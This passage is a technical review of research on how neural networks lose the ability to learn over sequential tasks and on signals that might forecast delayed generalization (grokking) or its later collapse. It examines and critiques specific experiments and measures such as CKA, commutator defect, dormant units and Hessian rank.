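Warm-starting experiments usually change the data only once. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues argue that such results give only a hint of what happens when a network has to keep learning, and they extend the test to thousands of tasks. One series consists of two-way ImageNet tasks, each with 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The network trains on each task for 250 epochs in batches of 100, or 3,000 steps. Accuracy often rose over the first few tasks, as one would expect if early tasks supplied useful features, but it had fallen to 77 per cent by the 2,000th task. A chance run of hard tasks cannot explain the fall, because they ran each setting 30 times with different task sequences.

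The learning algorithm was the same on early and late tasks, so Dohare and colleagues conclude that the cause of the lost ability to learn must lie in the weights. The optimizer also carries over a running average of gradients from earlier tasks, but their influence fades within the first few dozen of a task's 3,000 steps.

The weights leading into the two output units are set to zero at every task change, so the network's output no longer depends on the image. Apart from any bias on the output units, a network starting its second task therefore computes the same constant function as one starting its 2,000th. This is the strictest kind of match, although a trivial one, since neither network has learned anything about its new task yet. The networks differ in their hidden layers, so the difference in learning must come mainly from there. The first gradient step changes only the output weights,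 and its effect depends on the activity of the last hidden layer.

Dohare and colleagues consider the resets less than ideal for studying plasticity because resetting requires knowing when the task changes. In addition, the score is test accuracy, which alone does not show whether the late networks failed to fit the 1,200 training images or fitted them but generalized badly.

Another experiment took less computation and avoided the resets. Each task used the same 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with their pixels rearranged in a new random order, and the network saw every image once per task. Over 800 tasks, accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. It fell most in networks with 100 units per layer, but it also fell in those with 10,000. Accuracy also fell when the task changed only once every million images. The network starts each task with the answers it learned for the previous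 one, so it may not behave the same at the start of a late task as at the start of an early one.

When tasks get harder over time, scores fall even if the network learns as well as before. In the later *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues therefore compared their network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. They trained an 18-layer residual network on five classes of CIFAR-100 and added five more every 200 epochs until it had all 100. The continuing network was better at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and ended 5 per cent less accurate. It had already trained on the earlier classes when each new stage began, so the two networks are no better matched than those in warm-starting experiments.

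They also found that performance can collapse even when the task never changes. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on ground with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The robot's training data still changed, because its behaviour determined what it observed.

### Matched pairs with different histories

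The closest published experiment to a matched design is in Mutlu's *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026). This single-author preprint covers only small networks trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

Each pair of networks starts from the same random weights. One network learns the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then 5 to 9 for ten epochs, and the other learns them in reverse order. Both then train on all ten digits with the same sequence of batches, after the optimizer's averages are cleared. The networks have two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 hidden units and an output layer, with no normalization or weight decay. Mutlu counts a pair as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks reach at least 97 per cent test accuracy and differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 steps.

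To compare the networks internally, Mutlu uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activity of the same layer in the two networks, with one row per image and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert},$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer's activity is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's, so it ignores the order of the units. The history score is 1 minus the average CKA of the second convolutional layer and the hidden layer, so identical activity scores 0.

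The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.127 to 0.153) but gave different answers to 3.1 per cent of the test images, so they matched only in score. At 10,000 steps, across all 20 pairs, the average error rates were about 1.4 and 1.5 per cent, and the two networks gave different answers to 2.7 per cent of images. This figure would have been 2.9 per cent if they had never both been wrong on the same image. On average, therefore, at most about an eighth of either network's errors were on images that the other also got wrong.

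The difference did not fade with more training. In five pairs trained for 50,000 steps, the score was 0.153 at step 10,000 and 0.190 at the end, while the average accuracy gap was 0.18 points. Mutlu does not claim that the score was growing, because the statistical tests were inconclusive. The networks were trained without weight decay and may have largely fitted the training set, so there may have been little to make them more similar. Repeating the long run with weight decay would show whether the difference lasts under more common training conditions.

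In another experiment, one network in each pair was trained on upright digits and then on digits rotated by 90 degrees, and the other was trained on them in reverse order, so both learned all ten labels throughout. All five pairs matched in accuracy, with an average score of 0.162. In a further experiment, Mutlu replaced the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, so the gradient there is not zero. After 50,000 steps the average score was 0.115, compared with 0.155 for ReLU networks at the same learning rate. The score fell in all five pairs, but with so few pairs this is only suggestive.

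Some of the 0.139 score may come from networks' general sensitivity to small early changes and not from the order of the tasks. Kwok and colleagues found that such changes can lead copies of a network to different solutions, so two networks with the same task order but different batch orders might also score well above zero. Mutlu's controls do not include such pairs.

To check whether the difference affects learning, Mutlu froze each network after 10,000 steps and trained a new output layer on the activity of its 128 hidden units, using a small number of labelled digits. The table gives the average advantage of the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first.

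| Labelled images per digit | Advantage in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.01 | −0.03 to 2.04 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.07 to 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | −0.09 to 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.24 |

Networks with nearly equal accuracy thus differed slightly in how quickly a new output layer could learn from them, and the difference vanished with more labels. The evidence is modest, because only one of the four intervals, the one for 50 images, excludes zero. The advantage at 50 images remained when Mutlu averaged over five starting points for the new output layer, and the order was the same in 15 of the 20 pairs.

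This experiment does not fully test plasticity, because both networks had already been trained on the ten digits and their hidden layers could not change. Training the output layer uses only the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the output weights, so the experiment would not reveal whether one network's hidden weights learned much more slowly than the other's.

### What a decisive matched experiment would need

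A decisive experiment could keep Mutlu's pairs and train both networks on the same batches, as Mutlu did, but match the networks more closely and then give both an unfamiliar task. Networks whose accuracies are within 0.2 points can still disagree on 3 per cent of images, so the experiment would need to match their outputs on each image, for example by training one network to copy the other. Setting the output weights to zero, as Dohare and colleagues did, makes the outputs match exactly but erases the performance that made the networks comparable. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the result depends on how the networks are matched.

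On the new task, all the weights should be free to change, and both networks should again get identical batches and start with cleared optimizer averages. The experimenter should try several learning rates, because the network that learns faster at one rate may overshoot at another, as in the two-weight example. Measuring training loss and test accuracy, both after a fixed number of steps and after convergence, would distinguish slow learning, failure to fit and failure to generalize. Comparing both networks with a fresh one trained on the same task would show whether either network's earlier training helped or harmed it.

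The design also needs control pairs with the same task order but different batch orders, to measure how much networks diverge by chance. In Mutlu's test with 50 labelled images, the average difference was about half the standard deviation across pairs. Detecting an effect of that size four times out of five would take about 30 pairs, more than Mutlu used in any experiment.

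## Measurements that might predict late generalization

A network that has memorized its training data may generalize after another thousand steps, after a million, or never. In all three cases, its training accuracy is perfect and its test accuracy is poor, so these accuracies can't be used to predict whether or when it will generalize. Nanda and colleagues' diagnostic losses require the finished network, so other researchers have looked for signals they can compute during training.

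A useful signal should appear in runs that later generalize, be absent from runs that don't, and indicate how long generalization will take. Most studies check only that the signal appears before test accuracy rises in runs that generalize. Any quantity that changes early in every run would pass that check.

### Learning curves, activity and weight sizes

Learning curves are the easiest measurement to use, because they don't require examining the network's internals. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) notes that Notsawo and colleagues (2023) use oscillations early in the curves to predict later grokking. But oscillations can have other causes. In the two-weight network, they come from a learning rate that is too high for the kernel, so a rule that works for one training recipe may fail for another.

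Golechha (2024) proposed several measures of a network's activity and weights, which Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, computed for a network learning handwritten digits. Activation sparsity needs the training inputs. It is the share of unit activities, over all units and training examples, that fall below a chosen threshold. Absolute weight entropy needs only the weights:

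$$H = -\sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\log|w_{ij}|.$$

Golechha suggested that a sharp fall in H, the sum of −|w| ln|w| over a network's weights, signals generalization. But H depends on the size of the weights as well as their spread. Four weights of 0.25 give 1.39, while four weights of 1 give 0. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant can therefore change H without changing the network's output.

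In Prakash and Martin's main run, activation sparsity rose throughout training, with a slight bend near the peak of test accuracy. The network had already generalized by then, so the bend came too late to predict generalization. Sparsity was also similar at the peak and late in the run, when test accuracy had fallen a long way, so one sparsity measurement was not enough to determine how well the network generalized.

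### Curvature across the training path

A signal with more evidence behind it measures whether the order of two gradient steps matters. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, takes two random batches of training examples, A and B. One copy of the network takes a step on A and then on B, and another takes them in the reverse order. The commutator defect is the distance between the resulting weights, divided by the lengths of the two first steps:

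$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}.$$

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. If these gradients didn't change with the weights, the order of the batches would make no difference and D would be zero. For small steps, the numerator is about η²‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖, where H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives of the loss on each batch, which describe its curvature. Xu therefore treats D as a measure of curvature. Computing D requires the weights and training batches but no test data.

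If both gradients shrink tenfold while the curvature stays the same, the numerator of D shrinks tenfold and the denominator a hundredfold, so D rises tenfold. Gradients shrink when a network fits its training data, so part of any rise in D may reflect memorization rather than a coming change.

Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on half the table for each of six operations modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1. Xu counted the signal as present once D exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. The models generalized on four of the operations. In all 12 runs on those four (three per operation), the signal appeared 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent (1,117 steps on average).

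Networks trained on the other two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never generalized, but D still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value. In the runs that generalized, it eventually rose at least 513-fold. This difference doesn't help with forecasting, because the two groups overlap before generalization begins. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

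Xu then varied the learning rate 300-fold and fitted a power law to 43 runs. The lead time grew as the time of generalization raised to the power 1.27 (R² = 0.97). At the lowest learning rate, the signal came within the first 5 per cent of the run. The sweep included 72 runs on the four operations on which the networks generalize, so the fit apparently leaves out 29 in which no onset was detectable.

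The law cannot forecast generalization, because it takes the time of generalization as its input. Its close fit is also less impressive than it looks. Lead time is the time of generalization minus the time of the signal, so when the signal comes early, lead time nearly equals the time of generalization.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) repeats the test on two other tasks. SCAN turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck asks for the nesting depth at each point in a string of brackets. For SCAN, the fitted lead is 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network generalizes. For the slowest run, which generalized at step 115,000, this gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the signal before the start of training. The actual lead was 112,000 steps.

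The signal preceded generalization in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalized, and was absent in the twelfth. On Dyck, 15 runs generalized, and the paper gives the number in which the signal came first as 14 in some places and 15 in others. The length of the lead depends heavily on how generalization is defined. The table gives the step of each event for six runs, three on each task.

| Task and random seed | D rises | Test accuracy first reaches 95% | Test accuracy holds at 98% for three checks |
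|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

The average lead on Dyck is about 4,700 steps by the stricter standard, which the fitted laws use, and 800 by the looser one. All three Dyck runs have the same onset, yet one took more than twice as long as another to generalize by either standard. Two other SCAN runs had the same learning rate and the same onset, at step 1,500, but generalized at steps 4,000 and 16,000.

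Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but bases this on the fact that none of the controls generalized. A false positive would be a control in which D rose.

### What happens when the path or the curvature changes

Xu also found that a single direction accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variation in the attention weights over time in the arithmetic runs, so these weights moved along a narrow path. The difference between the two orders of steps, θ_AB − θ_BA, was almost perpendicular to this path. A random direction would be too, because in a space of 290,000 dimensions it lies almost entirely outside any 24 chosen directions. However, the path's directions contained 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the difference as random directions did.

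Xu tested whether motion across the path matters by reducing part of each gradient after step 500. The part along 16 main directions of an earlier run was kept in full. Removing three quarters of the rest delayed generalization by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented generalization in all 12 runs.

Confining training to 16 random directions also prevented generalization, so the strongest result shows mainly that 16 directions are too few. Xu relies on the intermediate strengths, at which the random version changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps. But 16 random directions hold almost none of the gradient, so removing three quarters of the gradient outside them shrinks nearly all of it by the same factor. Adam, the optimizer in these runs, largely cancels that change. The random version would therefore probably have had little effect whatever role the path plays.

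Raising the curvature signal directly did not speed up generalization on arithmetic. Xu pushed the weights along θ_AB − θ_BA every 50 steps, by 50 to 500 times the length of a gradient step. All 27 runs generalized at around step 3,200, no sooner than unaltered runs.

The results on the other tasks differ. On Dyck, Xu found that one such push cut the time to generalize from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented generalization within the allotted steps, while with repeated small noise the network generalized at about step 8,500. Xu calls this 32 per cent faster than the fastest of three unaltered runs, but that run generalized at about step 9,500, so the gain is about 11 per cent. The unaltered runs ranged from 9,500 to 17,500 steps, so the noise may have made no difference.

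Another measure did separate runs that generalized from runs without weight decay. Xu took ten consecutive changes in the attention weights at a time and measured the gap between the squared strengths of the second and third strongest directions among them. This gap shrank at least 15-fold before generalization in all 12 arithmetic runs that generalized, but shrank at all in only one of 12 runs without weight decay. The comparison does not show whether the gap tracks generalization or weight decay. Runs with weight decay on the two operations where networks never generalized would have been a better control.

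### Separation of classes in hidden layers

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how well a network's last hidden layer separates the possible answers. Let μ_c be the average activity over held-out examples whose correct answer is c. The inter/intra-class distance ratio is

$$\mathrm{ILDR} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2 \text{ over pairs of answers}}{\text{average squared distance of examples from their own } \mu_c}.$$

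The ratio rises when examples with the same answer draw together or those with different answers move apart. Golwala raises a flag when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, with 30 per cent of the table used for training, the ratio flag came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95 per cent. The average lead was 950 steps, with a standard deviation of 250. A similar flag based on a falling weight norm came after generalization in every run. On the composition of permutations, however, both flags came before generalization, the ratio flag by 14,800 steps and the weight-norm flag by 12,600. With 40 per cent of the multiplication table used for training, the ratio flag came 500 steps after generalization, and with half the table it came at the same time.

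The flag was a poor guide to how long was left, which ranged from 200 to 2,000 steps across five runs. Test accuracy 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7 to 99 per cent. In three of the runs it was between 31 and 37 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing, so anyone watching test accuracy in those runs would have seen it rising at about the same time as the flag appeared. The ratio also requires labelled held-out examples, which are enough to measure test accuracy directly.

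The timing of generalization varied even between runs with the same random seed. In three of Golwala's experiments, which apparently used the same settings, the runs with seed 42 generalized at steps 5,000, 5,900 and 6,400.

All the runs that tested the flag as a detector generalized, so they can't show how often it gives false alarms. In a separate experiment, Golwala cut the learning rate or the weight decay tenfold when the flag appeared. Cutting the learning rate stopped two of three runs from generalizing within 20,000 steps, and cutting the weight decay delayed generalization from an average of about step 5,600 to 16,300. These results show that generalization still depends on both settings after the flag appears. Golwala also takes them as evidence that the ratio tracks a condition for generalization, but the experiment did not directly change the separation of classes, so it does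 not show this.

### Generalization that later collapses

These studies end soon after a network generalizes. Prakash and Martin continued training to about ten million steps and found that test accuracy could fall again while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call anti-grokking. Unlike in ungrokking, the training data did not change.

Their main network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units and learned from 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay. Its test accuracy began to climb around step 100,000, peaked about step one million and then fell. They found a similar fall in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113.

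The paper's figures show that both networks lost a lot of accuracy but kept much of what they had learned, although the abstract says that accuracy collapses "back to chance". On the digits, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, when chance is 10 per cent. On modular addition, it fell from an average of 97 per cent to 68 per cent, with one snapshot at 60 per cent, when chance is below 1 per cent.

Prakash and Martin use two measures to detect the collapse. Both come from WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that Martin wrote and whose underlying theory he helped develop, and both require only the weights. For a weight matrix W with N inputs, the tool computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which show how strongly the layer responds in different directions.

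The first measure, α, describes how quickly the number of eigenvalues falls off as they get larger. The tool estimates α by fitting a curve of the form λ^(−α) to the largest eigenvalues. According to the theory, a layer generalizes best at α = 2 and has overfitted if α is lower.

The second measure counts an eigenvalue as a "correlation trap", a term from the tool's theory, if it is unusually large after the entries of W are shuffled at random. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the entries. For a large matrix of independent entries with variance σ², the eigenvalues should lie between fixed limits. For the first layer of the digit network, with 784 inputs and 200 units, the upper limit is about 2.27σ², and an eigenvalue well above it is a trap.

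A few very large weights are enough to create an eigenvalue above the limit. A single weight w guarantees an eigenvalue of at least w²/N, whatever the other weights are. Late in training, the first layer contained a weight of about −14.8, which guarantees an eigenvalue of about 0.28. The limit is about 0.06, based on the starting weights' variance of about 0.027.

The table gives average values for modular addition and for a second digit network, whose starting weights were only four times the usual size.

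| | Before generalization | Around the peak | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: test accuracy | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| Digits: α | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Digits: traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Addition: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition: α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Addition: traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The exponent α fell below 2 on the digits but rose back towards its early value on addition, so on addition it could not have distinguished a network that had yet to generalize from one that had stopped generalizing. Prakash and Martin say that α is about 2 at the peak for both tasks, but in their main digit experiment it averaged 2.9.

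The traps separated the phases more cleanly, but there is little evidence that they predict the collapse. They appeared at its onset, and none were present at the peak. The paper describes α as an early warning, but it also says that α fell below 2 just after the drop in test accuracy.

Traps also do not always mean that test accuracy collapses. When Prakash and Martin added a weight decay of 0.01 to the main digit network, test accuracy dipped slightly and then stayed near its peak, but two traps still appeared in the first layer and one in the second. Without weight decay, the averages were 7.5 and 1. Accuracy fell less with fewer traps, but one run with weight decay is not enough to tell how many traps are harmful. Rescaling a ReLU unit also changes the eigenvalues used to compute both measures without changing the network's output, so neither measure depends only on the function the network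 computes.

The cause of the collapse is still unknown. Prakash and Martin found that the strongest pattern in the first layer came to resemble a digit, and they propose that the network was memorizing particular training images. Softmax collapse cannot explain the result on the digits, because that network was trained on squared error. Another possible cause, which they don't test, is that Adam keeps making sizeable updates after the gradients have become tiny, with no weight decay to shrink the weights. In the second digit network, the weight norm rose from about 17 to 28 during the collapse.

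They also found many layers with α below 2 in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They suggest this might harm the models in unpredictable ways but did not test whether it does.

### A model in which the delay can be derived

Gning and Dohmatob study a model simple enough for its delay to follow from a formula. Each example has a label y, either 1 or −1, and two kinds of input. One input is εy, a weak but perfectly reliable signal. The other d inputs, z, are random noise unrelated to the label. The model's output is

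$$f = uv\,\varepsilon y + w\cdot z = \theta y + w\cdot z, \qquad \theta = \varepsilon uv,$$

with weights u, v and w. It trains on n examples by gradient flow on the squared error. On unseen data the noise only interferes, so the test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and θ measures how far the model relies on the signal.

If d is smaller than n, u and v start equal, and there is no weight decay, training has a fast part and a slow part.

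1. The noise weights w quickly fit the labels as well as they can, because in a finite sample the noise correlates with the labels by chance. They account for about a fraction d/n of the variation in the labels and leave ρ = 1 − d/n.
2. The remaining error drives the growth of θ, but only weakly, because the signal is small:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon\rho\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

3. As θ grows, the noise weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ. Test accuracy reaches a target p when θ reaches

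$$\delta = \frac{zc}{1+zc}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-d}},$$

where z is now the number with Φ(z) = p, or 1.645 for 95 per cent.

Solving the equation for θ from a starting value θ₀ gives the delay:

$$T = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon\rho}\,\log\frac{(1-\theta_0)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\delta)}.$$

The table shows how the delay depends on the number of noise inputs, with 400 examples, a signal strength of 0.01 and θ₀ = 0.001. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so a delay of 4,250 means 425,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

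| Noise inputs | Training accuracy from noise alone | θ needed for 95% test accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84% | 0.62 | 740 |
| 300 | 96% | 0.74 | 1,590 |
| 360 | 99.9% | 0.83 | 4,250 |

With 360 noise inputs, the model classifies nearly every training example correctly while its test accuracy is still 50 per cent, where it remains for a long time. As d approaches n, the noise weights also become slow to settle, and the model no longer reaches good test accuracy as soon as it has learned most of the signal. If d exceeds n, the model can use the noise to fit every label, and it never generalizes.

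The delay can occur without weight decay, which lengthens it in this model. With 360 noise inputs, a decay of 0.0001 increases the delay from 4,250 to about 5,170. With a decay of 0.001, the model never reaches 95 per cent, because learning a weak signal requires large u and v, and decay keeps them too small. In the arithmetic experiments, however, weight decay usually helped. Gning and Dohmatob simulated the model with 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, and it reached the target at times that agreed with the formula.

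The starting value θ₀ is the kind of hidden property a forecast would need. Two copies of the model with θ₀ of 0.001 and 0.0005 both have a test accuracy of about 50 per cent during the plateau and nearly identical training accuracy, but the second generalizes about 350 time units later. Unlike Xu's power law, the formula can give the delay in advance, but using it requires already knowing which input carries the signal and how strong that signal is.

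A real network has to find the useful feature, because it does not come as a separate input. Gning and Dohmatob say the next case to analyse is ReLU networks that learn sparse parity, in which the label depends on a few unknown inputs among many.

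## Measurements that might predict the loss of plasticity

Researchers can test a predictor of plasticity loss more directly than a predictor of grokking, because they don't have to wait for the outcome. They can test the plasticity of a copy of the network at any step and compare the result with their earlier measurements. They have mostly tested four measurements: the share of dormant units, the weight norm, the effective rank of a layer's activity, and the curvature of the loss. Each tracks plasticity in some experiments but not in others.

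### The four candidates

A unit that almost never responds contributes little to the output, and a ReLU unit that is silent on every input receives no gradient. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed counting units with very little activity, in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, use the same score, which divides a unit's average activity by the average for its layer:

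$$s_i = \frac{\overline{|h_i|}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\overline{|h_k|}}.$$

Here h_i is the output of unit i, the bar denotes an average over the inputs, and n is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score falls below a threshold. Suppose a layer has four units with average activities of 3, 1, 0.98 and 0.02. The layer average is 1.25, so the scores are 2.4, 0.8, 0.78 and 0.016. One of the four units is dormant at a threshold of 0.1, and none is at 0.01, the value Robine and colleagues use. The score also depends on how a network divides its scale between layers. If these are ReLU units, multiplying the last unit's incoming weights and bias by 50 and dividing its outgoing weights by 50 leaves the function unchanged but raises the unit's score to 0.67. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different numbers of dormant units.

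The weight norm is a candidate predictor because weights often grow while plasticity declines. Large weights lower the effective learning rate of normalized layers and often occur with a more sharply curved loss. The norm also rises with the number of weights. Ten thousand weights of size 0.1 have a norm of 10, and a million of the same size have a norm of 100, so comparing networks of different sizes requires the average size of a weight instead.

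A low effective rank suggests that a layer represents few distinct features, which would leave later layers little to build on when the task changes. Take a matrix M with one row per input and one column per unit. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, in decreasing order, measure how much of the activity lies along each independent direction. Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, count the directions needed to cover 99 per cent of the total:

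$$\mathrm{erank}(M) = \min\Big\{\, j : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{j}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i} > 0.99 \Big\}.$$

With singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, the first two make up 93 per cent of the sum and the first three 99.4 per cent, so the effective rank is 3. With values of 100, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the first alone makes up 99.1 per cent, so the effective rank is 1.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights move. Its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. For the loss ½(100x² + y²), with two weights x and y, the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. Gradient descent diverges along x at learning rates above 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, x reaches its best value in one step, but y needs about 230 steps to get nine tenths of the way to its own. High sharpness in one direction slows learning in flatter directions because it limits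 the learning rate.

Once the two-weight network abx has fitted its example, the only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian (the sharpness) is a² + b², which is also the tangent kernel. Networks A and B, which started with equal outputs, would have sharpnesses of 4 and about 100, respectively, after learning the target 2. Sharpness can therefore differ between networks that give the same output for every input.

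### Correlations that change sign

Lyle and colleagues tested four quantities on 128 deep Q-networks: the weight norm, the rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the share of inactive units. Deep Q-networks are agents that learn from rewards by predicting the future reward of each possible action. Their training targets come partly from an older copy of the same network, so the targets shift even when the input images stay the same.

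The researchers turned image classification into a game in which the agent sees an image from one of ten classes and picks one of ten actions. In one version, it earns a reward for naming the true class, and in another, for naming a random label attached to the image. In a third, each correct answer moves it one class closer to the last class, the only one that gives a reward. The images came from either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers paused training and ran their probe on a copy of the network, using ten random target functions.

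They reasoned that if a quantity causes plasticity loss, its correlation with plasticity should keep the same sign when other parts of the experiment change. None of the four quantities met this condition. Larger weight norms were correlated with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 images and slightly less on MNIST. The sign for weight rank also depended on the images, and the signs for feature rank and inactive units depended on how the game gave rewards. There was no correlation in many of the problems, and the correlations that did appear were weak. The 128 agents were spread over three games and two image sets, an average of only about 21 runs per combination, so some of the reversals may be noise.

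The test is good evidence against a universal predictor but weaker evidence against a cause, because one cause can hide the effect of another. In an invented example, two networks have weight norms of 10 and 20 and lose 0.1 and 0.2 of their plasticity. A third has a norm of only 5 but loses 0.8 because nearly all its units have died. Across the three networks, the norm is negatively correlated with plasticity loss, even though its growth reduced plasticity in the first two. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* reports that one cause can hide another in real networks too. When all the units have saturated, no gradient reaches the weights and they stop growing, so the norm can be a cause of plasticity loss without being correlated with it.

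Lyle and colleagues found curvature more promising. They started two copies of a network from the same weights, trained one by gradient descent on shifting targets, and moved the other by random steps of the same length. They then measured the Hessian of the loss for the task of slightly changing the network's outputs in random directions. Sharpness rose in both copies but much faster in the trained one. Gradients from different inputs began to conflict only in the trained copy, so that reducing the error on one input raised it on another. Training had therefore left the weights in a worse place for new learning than the random steps had.

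The learning curves on the probing tasks also suggest that the problem is slow learning. Networks copied late in training improved more gradually and erratically than networks copied early, but their loss did not flatten early at a high value. These agents therefore do not look like the trapped networks that Joudaki and colleagues describe.

The link to curvature weakened on larger problems. On 57 Atari video games, Lyle and colleagues saw no obvious relation between the eigenvalues of the Hessian and an agent's score. The similarity of gradients for different inputs was more closely related to learning in one game, Freeway, where agents either master the game or learn nothing. Gradients differed between inputs in every run that learned, and stayed nearly parallel in every run that failed. Lyle and colleagues ran only three random seeds per game and could not tell whether the parallel gradients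 caused the failures or resulted from them.

### Counterexamples from activation functions

Lewandowski and colleagues looked for a counterexample to each explanation. They chose 1,280 MNIST digits that even a linear classifier can separate, shuffled the labels periodically and trained for 200 epochs on each new labelling. They varied only the activation function, ran each setting 30 times and recorded the error at the end of each task.

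| Activation | Plasticity | Measurement that points the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | Lost | Dormant units do not increase, and updates get larger |
| Tanh | Kept | Effective rank of the features falls |
| None (linear network) | Kept | Weight norm grows |

ReLU networks also lost plasticity, and both ReLU and leaky-ReLU networks eventually had higher error than the linear network. The linear network could do this well only because the task was small. A linear map from 784 pixels to ten labels has 7,840 weights, far more than the 1,280 examples it had to fit.

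To test feature rank further, Lewandowski and colleagues added a penalty that pushes a layer's activity to spread over all its directions. In a leaky-ReLU network, the penalty raised the rank, but plasticity still declined. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, both the rank and the error rose. In other experiments, networks with different penalties on their weights kept their plasticity while their feature rank fell.

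The counterexamples depend on the task. When Lewandowski and colleagues used all of MNIST, tanh networks lost plasticity too. Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection*, ran a similar test with 1,200 randomly labelled digits, 200 epochs per task and 250 tasks, and their tanh networks declined severely. The disagreement may be partly due to scoring. Razavi Rohani and colleagues average accuracy over the whole of each task, while Lewandowski and colleagues use the error at its end. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that an average includes the high error just after the labels change, so it can show a decline even when networks reach the same accuracy at the end of every task.

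### Counting directions of curvature

In a small experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues noticed that only networks with nonlinear activations lost plasticity. They proposed that such networks lose directions of curvature, which they measure as the effective rank of the Hessian at the first step of a new task, when the data have changed but the weights have not.

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so they replaced it with a sum over examples,

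$$H \approx \sum_i g_i g_i^{\top},$$

where g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i. The nonzero eigenvalues of this sum equal those of a small matrix whose entries are the products g_i·g_j. For a network with one output and a squared-error loss,

$$g_i\cdot g_j = e_i\,e_j\,K(x_i,x_j),$$

where e_i is the error on example i and K is the tangent kernel. Their measurement therefore counts the independent directions in the tangent kernel after weighting each example by its error on the new task.

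They justify the replacement by arguing that a direction without curvature also has no gradient. This is not true in general, since a loss that falls in a straight line has a slope but no curvature. The support for the method comes instead from their comparison with the exact Hessian in small networks, where the approximation was accurate for the first few tasks and less accurate later, though it still followed the trend.

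The curvature proposal did better than its rivals in its proposers' own tests, which covered MNIST with rearranged pixels, MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels, and a series of 500 two-way ImageNet tasks. The number of curvature directions tended to fall when the error of nonlinear networks rose over the tasks, and it stayed roughly constant when the networks kept their plasticity. An 18-layer residual network with batch normalization showed the same pattern. Wider and deeper networks also lost plasticity, but later.

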